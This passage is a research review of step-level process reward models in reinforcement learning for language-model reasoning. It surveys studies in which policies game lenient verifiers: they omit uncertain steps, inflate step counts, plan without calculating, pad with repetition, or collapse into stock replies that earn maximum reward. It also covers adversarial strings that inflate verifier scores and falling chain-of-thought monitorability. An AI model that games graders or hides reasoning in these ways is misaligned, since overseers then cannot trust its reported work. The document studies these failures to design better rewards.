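The table shows results for Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on equations and on additions with longer numbers than it had trained on. It compares training on full solutions alone with training on the mixture after five rounds.

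| Problems | Average steps, full solutions | Average steps, mixture | Accuracy, full solutions | Accuracy, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations like those in training | 3.19 | 2.43 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Somewhat longer equations | 4.79 | 4.05 | 85.9% | 90.7% |
| Additions with one longer number | 3.25 | 1.49 | 0.1% | 14.0% |

The model could use fewer steps without losing accuracy, and it often did better on harder problems. But models trained only on full solutions also skipped steps when equations were longer than those in their training data, and this made them less accurate. Unfamiliar problems can therefore cause jumps even without reinforcement learning.

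*Mind the Gap* found that deleting steps from training solutions was harmful, but its researchers chose which steps to delete. Liu, Guo and colleagues let the model choose what to leave out, checked that it still got the right answer, and kept the full solutions in the training mixture. A prefix fraction applied only to wrong answers lacks this protection, because a chain can earn credit for an omission that made its answer wrong.

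### Reasoning that models do not write down

Models are also becoming better at solving problems without a written chain. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that this ability improves as the base model's perplexity falls. The base model is the model before any fine-tuning, and lower perplexity means it predicts text better. Some architecture changes also improve the ability. The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that the ability correlates strongly with lower perplexity. Since developers train base models to predict text well, they are likely to keep improving this ability even if they don't intend to.

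A jump can reach the right answer because the model did the missing step internally. A model that can do this also loses less reliability when it leaves a step out, so leaving it out is more likely to raise its score.

If a newer model trained on step rewards makes more jumps in reasoning than an older one trained on outcome rewards, the cause may be the newer base model rather than the reward.

### How to test whether a step reward caused the jumps

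To isolate the effect of the step reward, the direct test proposed earlier should give both copies of the policy the outcome reward, add the prefix fraction for only one, and train both on the same problems for the same number of updates. A third copy could receive the outcome reward plus a bonus for using fewer steps, which would show the effect of rewarding brevity without the step reward. Each version would need several runs, since chance affects which behaviours a policy samples and reinforces.

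Before training, the researchers would list the steps that each valid method requires. They would then run the starting policy many times from a correct prefix and record how often it got the next step right. After training, they would count how often each copy left out the content of each step, because merging steps could also lower the number of steps, as in the ScalePRM experiments.

The following invented figures show how the comparison would work.

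| Step | Success rate before training | Omitted after outcome reward | Omitted after step reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 60% | 8% | 20% | 12 points |
| Safe | 95% | 6% | 7% | 1 point |

Here the step reward raises the omission rate by 11 points more for the uncertain step than for the safe one. The two steps should come at similar positions in their chains, because omitting even a safe step near the end can raise the prefix fraction.

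The other causes should leave different patterns. A habit learned from human solutions should mostly remove easy steps and appear in every copy. Recalled answers should occur mostly on problems that the starting policy can answer without written reasoning, which the researchers could identify in advance and analyse separately. If the copy trained on the prefix fraction dropped safe and uncertain steps equally often, the reward would be shortening its chains without teaching it to avoid uncertain steps in particular.

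## Whether a verifier notices a missing step

Leaving out a step raises step rewards only if the verifier usually doesn't penalize the gap. That depends on what the verifier checks and how well it does so.

### Truth, support and completeness

Here is a short proof that the square of an odd number always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8:

1. Write the odd number as 2k + 1.
2. Its square is 4k(k + 1) + 1.
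3. One of k and k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) is even.
4. So 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8.
5. So the square leaves a remainder of 1.

A verifier can check whether each line is true, whether it follows from the lines before it, and whether the argument lacks anything it needs. These checks give different results when a line is missing.

| Line left out | Is every remaining line true? | Does each follow from earlier lines? | Is the argument complete? |
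|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Line 3 | Yes | No, line 4 needs a reason | No |
| Line 5 | Yes | Yes | No, the conclusion is missing |

A verifier that checks only whether each written step is true never detects a missing one. A verifier that checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones can detect that the third line is missing, unless it itself supplies the fact that one of two consecutive numbers is even. Only a verifier that checks for completeness detects a chain that stops early.

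Many judges receive instructions that don't mention missing steps. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reproduces a prompt from the Hard2Verify benchmark that counts a step as correct if its content is correct and consistent with the problem and all previous steps. Line 4 passes this test without line 3, because it is true and contradicts nothing. It would also pass with the SGPO judge, which looks for the first clear mistake.

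Other instructions do mention gaps but treat them leniently. A grading prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena evaluation platform, distinguishes a critical error, which breaks the argument, from a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the argument for it is incomplete. The grader keeps checking after a gap. Anyone basing a step reward on this prompt would have to decide whether a gap ends the correct prefix. If only critical errors ended it, a policy could leave out line 3 without losing reward.

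*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives its verifier a more precise rule. A missing justification is a critical error if the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not supply it by standard methods. Leaving out line 3 is acceptable under this rule, since most readers could fill it in.

That rule is sensible for marking proofs, but in training it can let the policy skip steps it often gets wrong, as long as a reader would find them easy. Any competent reader of the fraction problem can supply the ratio 2/5, while the policy in the worked example gets it right only 60% of the time. The policy could leave out this step without breaking the rule.

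### Solutions with a step deleted

Madiraju (2026) ran the most direct test in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleting a required calculation from worked solutions to school word problems. Four open models, with roughly 2 to 26 billion parameters, judged whether the answer followed in these solutions, in the intact ones, and in versions with an invented supporting fact. The table shows how many of the 150 solutions of each kind each model called invalid.

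| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges therefore passed 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. Qwen2.5-3B approved almost everything, so its result is weak evidence about gaps in particular. Gemma-4-26B's result is more informative because it could find fault with solutions but rarely did so because of a gap. It rejected 44 solutions with an invented fact but only 7 with a deleted step, compared with 3 intact ones.

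Madiraju points out that passing these solutions is defensible. The judges had to assess whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step, and a reader can often infer the missing calculation. The rates therefore measure insensitivity to omissions and do not prove that the judges accept invalid reasoning. But insensitivity in a step reward is enough to give the policy an incentive to skip uncertain steps.

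Verifiers designed to check completeness also miss gaps. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to check whether a solution's reasoning justified its answer. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of GPT-5.4, a stronger model, and inspected the 17 solutions on which the two disagreed. GPT-5.4 was right about 13 of them. In 10 cases, GPT-OSS-120B had accepted a solution that omitted an important step.

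The researchers nevertheless kept the weaker verifier, mainly because running GPT-5.4 on the full benchmark would have cost about $4,800. Reinforcement learning can require far more verdicts than a benchmark, so developers have the same reason to choose a cheaper, more lenient verifier.

*LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, gives an example of judges overlooking a gap. One of the numbered rules in a problem states that anything that is operational and has dispensers is controlled. Given something with both properties, a model concluded that it was controlled without citing the rule. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language model judges accepted it. The paper attributes their acceptance to a tendency to fill in missing premises. A human marker might also have accepted the step, since the rule was available to the solver.

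### Benchmarks with missing premises

Two benchmarks for PRMs include categories for missing material. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert flaws into correct solutions from the data that Lightman and colleagues collected. One of their nine categories, prerequisite sensitivity, has 756 solutions in which a critical premise, assumption or condition is missing or mistaken. The benchmark's score combines performance on correct and wrong steps, and random guessing scores about 50.

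| Verifier | Prerequisite sensitivity | All categories |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 66.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 60.9 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 60.3 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.6 | 65.5 |
| Average of 14 open PRMs | 54.4 | 57.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score in this category, 63.3, on a subset of the problems. The open PRMs were on average barely better than chance, and scored lower only on redundant steps and circular reasoning. But the category includes both missing and mistaken premises, and the score cannot be converted into the share of gaps that a PRM accepts.

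*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides missing material into four categories. The next table compares Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with o3-mini, the best model tested.

| What is missing | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A subproblem or condition in the plan | 61.7 | 70.4 |
| A definition or principle needed for the solution | 61.8 | 71.3 |
| A premise of a deduction | 66.6 | 73.9 |
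| An earlier result needed for the final conclusion | 75.0 | 78.7 |
| All 20 error types | 68.0 | 75.7 |

Here, missing material was on average only slightly harder to detect than other errors. GPT-4o also wrote these flaws and may have added false statements when it removed a premise. A PRM could then score well by detecting the false statements, even if it missed the gap.

An example from Li, Yu and colleagues shows why it matters which step a verifier flags. A five-step solution to a differential equation should have used a known point to find a constant, but the plan in step 2 left this out, so the constant stayed undetermined and the answer was wrong. The PRM flagged step 5 but not step 2. If the solution were scored by prefix fraction, this delay would raise the score from 1/5 to 4/5.

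### Why PRMs accept wrong steps

There is more data on wrong steps in general. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B correctly classifies 95.36% of the correct steps in PRMBench but only 30.66% of the wrong ones. Li, Yu and colleagues had found the same bias toward approving steps a year earlier on their own benchmark, though it was less severe.

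| Verifier | PRMBench, correct steps | PRMBench, wrong steps | Socratic-PRMBench, correct steps | Socratic-PRMBench, wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 90.8% | 42.9% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 83.0% | 57.5% |

The benchmarks contain different errors, so the difference in scores doesn't show that the PRMs got worse. Not all PRMs are lenient, either. On Socratic-PRMBench, Skywork-PRM-7B correctly classified 93.0% of wrong steps but only 22.7% of correct ones.

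Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency partly to the training data. In PRM800K, the collection of human step labels from Lightman and colleagues, only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout, but 73.1% of the steps are correct because most wrong solutions contain many correct steps. Developers usually train a PRM to label each step separately. When the PRM can't distinguish right from wrong among plausible steps, favouring the more common label usually reduces its training error.

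False approvals do more harm than false rejections when a verifier selects among finished solutions. Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability p, and the verifier approves every right solution and a share α of the wrong ones. The chance that the selected solution is right cannot exceed p ÷ (p + (1 − p)α), however many solutions the policy samples. If one solution in five is right and the verifier approves half of the wrong ones, the limit is one third. False rejections only require the policy to sample more solutions.

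Their remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps after the same prefix. The training loss, −log σ(r₁ − r₂), falls as the better step's score, r₁, rises above the worse step's score, r₂, where σ is the sigmoid. The human labels yielded about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues increased this to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as the worse option. They discarded the pairs that the PRM misranked and trained on the rest from easy to hard.

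The added pairs target jumps. After the first two lines of the proof about odd squares, for example, line 4 would count as a worse continuation than line 3 because it comes too early. PRISM therefore teaches a PRM to penalise skipped steps without new human labels. The PRM may also penalise harmless compression, since PRISM treats a later step as worse even if a reader could easily follow it.

PRISM cut the share of wrong steps that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B approved from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps it rejected rose from under 5% to 12.7%. Training on the enlarged data with the usual loss reduced false approvals only to 67.0%, so most of the reduction came from comparing steps. The prerequisite sensitivity score rose from 57.7 to 62.4, still far below the human score.

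When Agrawal and colleagues used each PRM to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, the PRISM version raised accuracy on school word problems from 31.2% to 42.5% but lowered it on olympiad problems from 5.0% to 4.0%. They do not report whether the policy skipped fewer steps.

### Three levels of pressure on a PRM

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested PRMs in three ways: editing solutions, searching for text that inflates the score, and training a policy on the PRM's scores alone.

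The first test uses eight kinds of edit. Four preserve the meaning and should not change the score. The other four break the link between problem and solution or insert a false assumption, and should lower the score. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a step | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
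| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the content within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the problem | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the problem | −0.07 | −0.20 |

None of the edits deletes a step or changes the order of steps. The closest is removing the problem, which takes away the premises of the whole solution. This lowered the Qwen PRM's score by only 0.07 on average, so most solutions scored almost as high without the problem. The score changed far more when the numbers in the problem contradicted those in the solution.

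In the second test, Tiwari and colleagues searched for token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A 100-token string raised a smaller Skywork PRM's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on the solutions used in the search, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on other solutions. The Qwen PRM resisted this attack. Its score for a solution is the lowest score it gives any step, so approving one more step cannot raise the solution's score.

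The same scoring rule failed in the third test. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems, with only the PRM's scores as the reward. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached its maximum within 100 updates, but accuracy fell to zero because the policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so no step lowered the score. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions, and accuracy never rose above about 4%.

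The collapse under the Qwen PRM is the clearest observed case of omission, because merging steps cannot explain a response with no mathematics in it. A prefix fraction would also give this one-sentence response the maximum score. But the policy dropped every step, including any it could have got right, and there was no reward for correct answers to discourage this.

### Training against verifiers with known flaws

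Arunkumar and colleagues designed their access-rule experiment to show how different flaws in a verifier affect training. Their program could examine all 124,416 possible situations, so it could find every smallest set of features that settles a decision. The exact score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that matter, and recall is the share of one of these smallest sets that the explanation cites.

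They degraded this score in seven ways and trained the same policy against each version. In these runs, they used the exact score only to grade every rollout, not to train the policy. The policy started at 0.731, and training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.871 on average. Where the table gives two results for the same setting, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier | Flaw | Exact score after training |
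|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features if the cited ones settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Ignores irrelevant features and measures only recall | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy | Misreads whether the explanation cites a feature 5%, 15% or 30% of the time | 0.821 at 5%; 0.678, 0.648 at 15%; 0.641 at 30% |
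| Coarse | Cannot distinguish related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

Training on the recall-only score led to the same padding as training on the sufficiency score, because both scores penalised something the policy could easily do too little. Random misreading also did a lot of damage, but it didn't push the policy towards any particular behaviour. Arunkumar and colleagues compared the damage from each verifier with how often it scored the worse of two explanations higher. At the same rate of these mistakes, verifiers that scored too high on average did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

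Lenient verifiers were also more harmful in a second implementation, with a ratio of 3.2, but the 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. Training on the sufficiency score lowered the exact score by 0.02 to 0.10, much less than the 0.22 in the first implementation. In one pair of runs, a weak policy lost 0.017, while a version with more initial training lost 0.087. A policy may therefore need some competence before it can exploit a lenient verifier.

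None of the seven flaws consists only of failing to detect a missing reason. The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers penalise missing reasons and overlook only superfluous ones. The outcome-only verifier overlooks both, but nearly every rollout stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 updates gave no signal. The coarse verifier can fail to detect that a feature is missing if the explanation cites a related one, and the outdated verifier can do so if the feature matters only under the rule it lacks. Neither flaw rewards leaving out reasons in general.

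Nobody has reported training a policy with a verifier that measures only precision. If a decision depends on three features and the explanation cites just one of them, precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and the exact score is 0.5. A precision-only verifier would give this explanation the maximum score. By the same reasoning that explains the padding, a policy trained with that verifier should learn to cite one safe feature and leave out the rest.

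Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also measured each verifier's mistakes by having it score pairs of explanations of known quality. Developers could similarly test whether a step verifier detects missing steps by having it score full chains and copies with a necessary line deleted, then counting how often the copy gets the higher reward.

### Are these verifiers lenient enough for omission to pay?

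In the worked example, leaving out the ratio increases the expected reward if the verifier accepts the next line more than about 49% of the time. All four of Madiraju's judges passed gaps far more often than that. But if the policy does the hidden step only as reliably as the written one, the next line is right 57% of the time. The table multiplies this 57% by each judge's pass rate, assuming that the judge rejects every wrong line.

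| Judge | Gaps passed | Next line accepted | Does omission pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 78.0% | 44% | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.0% | 52% | Yes |
| Gemma-4-26B | 95.3% | 54% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.7% | 56% | Yes |

Under these assumptions, a judge would remove the incentive to skip steps by catching about 14% of gaps. If the policy instead writes the next line just as reliably without writing out the ratio, the judge has to catch about 48%, far more than any of the four judges catches.

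Real verifiers also accept some wrong lines, which makes writing the uncertain step safer. Suppose the verifier has the error rates of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench and judges each line independently. It then accepts the uncertain step 85% of the time, although the policy gets the step right only 60% of the time, so the break-even acceptance rate for the line after a gap rises from 49% to 78%.

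If this PRM treated a jump like any other wrong step, it would accept the line 69% of the time, and omission would not increase the policy's expected reward. Omission would increase it if the PRM ignored the gap, because it would then accept the line 84% of the time. A PRM that often accepts wrong steps therefore creates the incentive to omit steps only if it accepts gaps more often than false statements, as Gemma-4-26B did in Madiraju's test. No known published test measures this difference for a PRM that developers use as a reward.

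Madiraju's figures cannot fill this gap, because each judge gave one verdict per solution, and computing a prefix fraction requires a verdict on each step. The deleted steps also came from correct solutions, whereas SGPO scores the steps of incorrect solutions, where an omission may leave a false line for the judge to find.

In another of Madiraju's experiments, Gemma-4-E2B continued chains in which an intermediate value was either missing or false. When the value was missing early, midway or late in the chain, the model reached the right answer 42%, 78% and 98% of the time, respectively. When the value was false, the rates were 19%, 23% and 35%. Omitting a value did less harm than getting it wrong, but an honest attempt may also get it right, so comparing omission with an attempt would require the success rate for correct values too.

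Average pass rates may also understate the problem, because GRPO reinforces the omissions that a verifier fails to catch. Even if the verifier catches most gaps, the policy could learn to produce mainly the kinds that the verifier misses.

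## Crediting the correct part of a chain and penalising the rest

The prefix fraction gives a whole chain one score, so the correct steps of a wrong chain get the same advantage as the mistake that follows them. VPPO, Cliff and PURE give different parts of a chain different advantages. None of them rewards the correct prefix as a share of the chain's length, so the policy has one less reason to drop steps.

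### Credit assignment

Credit assignment means working out how much each decision contributed to a result. Giving every token of a rollout the same advantage is a crude way to do this. If two rollouts share their first two lines and only one reaches the right answer, the update pushes the probability of those lines both up and down. *R³L* (2026), a paper on learning from retried attempts, avoids this conflict by leaving the shared lines out of the update.

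Some methods locate the decisive step by restarting from the middle of a chain. VinePPO, which the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes, samples several continuations from a prefix and estimates the prefix's value from their average outcome reward. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the policy itself identifies the faulty step in a wrong rollout, and training resumes from that point with fresh continuations. These methods judge a step by its effect on the final answer, but they need many extra samples. Using a small PRM to find the error takes less compute. In the VPPO experiments, each update took only about 1.1 times as long with this approach.

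### VPPO

Liu and colleagues call their method Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). The policy numbers its steps, and if the final answer is wrong, a PRM scores each step. The first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. Each token then receives a value:

- 1 if the final answer is right;
- α, normally 0.5, if the answer is wrong but the token comes before the first error;
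- 0 from the first error onwards.

A token's advantage is its value minus the group mean, which is the average of the rollouts' mean token values. Liu and colleagues drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation because a very small standard deviation can inflate the advantages. For a policy that already follows instructions well, they also set negative advantages in the correct prefix to zero.

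If the PRM finds no error in a wrong rollout, every token gets 0. A chain that stops before making a mistake therefore gets no credit, whereas the prefix fraction would give it full credit.

Liu and colleagues chose the threshold using 1,700 chains with known first errors. At 0.8, the PRM flagged the first error in 63% of them, an earlier step in 25% and a later one in 7%, and found no error in the rest. An early flag penalises a correct step, though Liu and colleagues consider it harmless because the credited steps are still correct. If the PRM tends to reject a difficult kind of step even when it is correct, the policy will learn to avoid it.

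Crediting the whole correct prefix led to what Liu and colleagues call step inflation. A long step that contains an error earns nothing, but if the policy splits it up, the pieces before the error earn α. In one example, a policy trained this way took 26 steps to solve an inverse-function problem that another policy solved in four.

To fix this, they withhold credit from the last part of the prefix, a stretch as long as the problem statement. A token then earns α only if the chain stays correct for some distance after it, so small steps just before an error no longer earn credit. This reduced the number of steps and raised average accuracy from 34.4% to 35.4% for the smaller base model.

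The next table compares VPPO with GRPO and with SGPO's reward based on the prefix fraction. Accuracy is the average over eight mathematics benchmarks. Pass@128 is the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is right, measured on two years of AIME problems.

| Policy | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, SGPO reward | Accuracy, VPPO | Pass@128, GRPO | Pass@128, SGPO reward | Pass@128, VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
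| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 32.4 | 35.4 | 49.9 | 44.4 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 68.1 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

VPPO has the best average throughout, although GRPO is slightly ahead on Qwen3-4B with 8 or 16 attempts. Part of the gain comes from dropping the standard deviation. GRPO without it scores 34.0, 37.0 and 43.3, so the prefix credit accounts for the remaining 1.0 to 1.5 points. Raising α to 0.9 lowers the smaller base model's accuracy to 33.0, below GRPO's.

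For this comparison, Liu and colleagues emailed SGPO's developers for the constants in the SGPO reward. In the notation used earlier, the developers' values are a steepness of 10 and a threshold of 2, which match neither reading of the published values. With these constants, a wrong rollout receives a reward of at most 0.00005. The SGPO reward therefore acts like a plain outcome reward whenever a group contains a right answer, and the comparison mostly tests how the two methods treat groups with no right answers.

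Liu and colleagues also prove that prefix credit can speed up learning in a simple case where a chain consists of H choices between two options and only one sequence is correct. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 2 to the power H with an outcome reward, but roughly in proportion to H with prefix credit. The proof assumes that the verifier always finds the first error and that every chain has H steps, so the policy cannot skip one.

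### Cliff

*Cliff* (September 2026) uses an ordinary language model as the judge. The judge first solves the problem itself. If its answer is wrong, training falls back on GRPO for that problem. Otherwise the judge compares each rollout with its own solution, sentence by sentence, and reports the first mistake.

Judging accuracy depends heavily on the reference solution. The open model Qwen3-32B correctly judged 91% of 50 right and 50 wrong solutions when it had a correct reference, and it placed the first mistake an average of 3.3 sentences from where human experts did. Its accuracy fell to 60% with an incorrect reference.

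Let A be the advantage that GRPO gives a right rollout and B the negative advantage it gives a wrong one. *Cliff* assigns:

- A − b to every token of a right rollout;
- λA − b to tokens before the first mistake in a wrong rollout;
- B − b to the mistake and everything after it.

The offset b makes the advantages average to zero across all tokens in the group. The main experiments set λ to zero, so a correct prefix gets an advantage of −b, which is usually slightly negative. In this form, *Cliff* mostly avoids penalising the correct prefix but gives it no bonus.

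The value of a correct prefix depends on the group. If we rescale the values so that a right rollout is worth 1 and a mistake 0, a correct prefix is worth μ + λ(1 − μ), where μ is the share of right answers in the group. When λ is zero, the prefix is worth 0.25 if one rollout in four is right, and 0.5 if two are. VPPO fixes this value at 0.5. *Cliff* also skips groups in which every answer is wrong, so it does not help with the groups that first motivated step rewards.

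Each of the 12 scenarios pairs one of two small policies with one of three judges, in either mathematics or programming. The table gives average accuracy and, where a judge was used, the range across the three judges. In the fourth column, the judge only decided whether each rollout was right or wrong.

| Policy and task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with a judge | *Cliff* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
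| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 50.7 | 61.7 | 61.2–62.4 | 63.7–65.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 15.1 | 24.2 | 24.8–25.5 | 25.6–26.0 |
| Phi-4-mini, mathematics | 40.2 | 49.8 | 49.9–50.2 | 50.9–51.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, programming | 18.3 | 21.7 | 22.0–24.9 | 23.3–24.9 |

*Cliff* beat plain GRPO in all 12 scenarios. It also beat GRPO with the same judge in 11 and virtually tied with it in the other, so locating the mistake helped more than having a judge alone. When the researchers used either of the two open judges without checking the judge's own answers, Phi-4-mini did worse at mathematics than under plain GRPO.

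*Cliff* gives two conditions that together rule out length hacking, in which a policy gains by writing more without reasoning better. One is that a correct rollout must always have a higher total advantage than an incorrect one. Otherwise, because the total grows with length, a very long incorrect rollout could have a higher total than a short correct one. This condition holds if λ is below the average length of correct rollouts divided by the maximum length, a ratio of about 0.3 in the experiments.

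The other condition is the one on padding described earlier, that λA must not exceed b. It is much stricter, and it is the reason for setting λ to zero. The researchers also tried larger values with Qwen3-4B on mathematics:

| Training | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.7 | 1,279 |
| *Cliff*, λ = 0 | 65.7 | 1,506 |
| *Cliff*, λ = 0.5 | 64.7 | 1,481 |
| *Cliff*, λ = 1 | 64.0 | 1,959 |

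Responses became much longer only at λ = 1, where a correct prefix receives as much reward per token as a correct answer. Both conditions fail at λ = 0.5, but responses did not get longer, so violating the conditions does not guarantee reward hacking.

*Cliff* argues that the padding condition is not essential, because a longer correct prefix is hacking only if the added steps are padding or repetition, which the judge should detect. But the judge's instructions forbid it to flag steps that are merely unnecessary or verbose. The argument also covers only additions, and a policy can postpone its first mistake by leaving out the step where it would have made one, which leaves no extra text for the judge to flag.

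Rollouts that reach the length limit may contain an unfinished argument but no mistake, so *Cliff* treats them as wrong from the first token.

### PURE and the lowest step score

PURE, Cheng and colleagues' method, changes how later rewards count towards earlier steps. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a few high-scoring steps can then make up for a wrong one.

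Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rollout that rotates a complex number. It begins with three steps of general planning, followed by six steps of calculation. The table covers the steps up to the first mistake. The process reward model (PRM) gives positive scores to correct steps and negative scores to wrong ones.

| Step | PRM score | Advantage, sum | Advantage, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
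| Planning 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| Planning 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| Planning 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| Calculation 1, correct | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| Calculation 2, wrong | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |

Summing the rewards makes planning more probable and calculation less probable, including the correct first calculation. The policy can raise its reward by planning and never calculating.

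PURE replaces the sum with the lowest score. It credits every step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, and later steps with zero. To implement this, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), then add the results as usual. When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. They trained with T = 0.1, while the table uses T = 1, which gives more weight to the other scores.

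In a wrong chain, PURE discourages everything up to the worst step and has little effect on the rest, whereas VPPO favours the correct prefix and discourages everything from the error onwards.

With the sum, policies collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 their average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many updates as runs with an outcome reward to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

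### Three failures in the PURE experiments

When step rewards were summed, policies learned to describe a solution without carrying it out. One policy, asked to add three trigonometric fractions, wrote seven headed steps about which identities to apply but never calculated anything. It had dropped the calculations, which tend to contain errors, and kept the kind of step that scores well. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how often the policy did these calculations correctly before training, so the example shows that it omitted steps but does not prove that it did so because they were uncertain.

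*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* reports a similar failure in video-editing agents. With a constant weight on the process reward, the agent made 166 tool calls per task and ran out of budget in 44.1% of rollouts, compared with 52 calls and 0.3% with an outcome reward alone.

When Cheng and colleagues used a step-level baseline, policies wrote whole solutions as a single step. For every step, the algorithm subtracted the average reward per step in the other rollouts.

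Suppose two solutions have the same text and the same total process reward of 0.9, but one is split into five steps and the other has only one. Each solution's baseline is the other's average reward per step. The five-step solution has a baseline of 0.9, and subtracting it once for each step leaves −3.6 at the first step. The one-step solution has a baseline of 0.9 ÷ 5 = 0.18, which leaves 0.72. The policy therefore learned to avoid the blank lines that separated its steps. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the baseline over tokens and scaling it by the maximum response length, which is the same for every rollout.

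Policies trained only on the PRM's scores eventually stopped writing solution steps and replied with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step from the text before it, so the score cannot reflect whether a solution follows. Taking the minimum of the step rewards does not prevent this, as Tiwari and colleagues also found when their policy learned to give every problem the same one-sentence reply. In the main run, the policy collapsed at update 270, when correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's reward rose.

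### Adding ground-truth rewards

To prevent this collapse, Cheng and colleagues added an outcome reward on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. The table shows the average accuracy of each run's best checkpoint over five benchmarks.

| Policy | PRM only | Outcome only | PRM plus outcome on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
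| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The combination did best for all three policies, but for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the advantage came from one small competition set, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. Over the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0 and the outcome reward 45.3.

Ground-truth rewards can also reinforce unwanted behaviour. In a run with doubled process rewards, some long, highly repetitive responses ended in the right answer and so received the outcome reward. Training collapsed within five updates of the first such response. Cheng and colleagues tried counting these responses as wrong, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, and their detector missed this repetition.

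*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the PURE method with two other PRMs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in under 50 updates with a PRM trained on human step labels, but finished training with no sign of hacking when the PRM was trained without labels, from a language model's estimates of where the first error lies. How long the minimum prevents hacking therefore depends heavily on the PRM. Qwen2.5-7B hacked each PRM in at least one run before training ended, even when a tenth of the problems had outcome rewards.

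### The five-step example under each design

None of the three main papers measured how often policies skipped necessary steps. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues tracked accuracy, rewards, length and repetition, and described the failures through examples. *Cliff* measured accuracy, length and the position of the first mistake.

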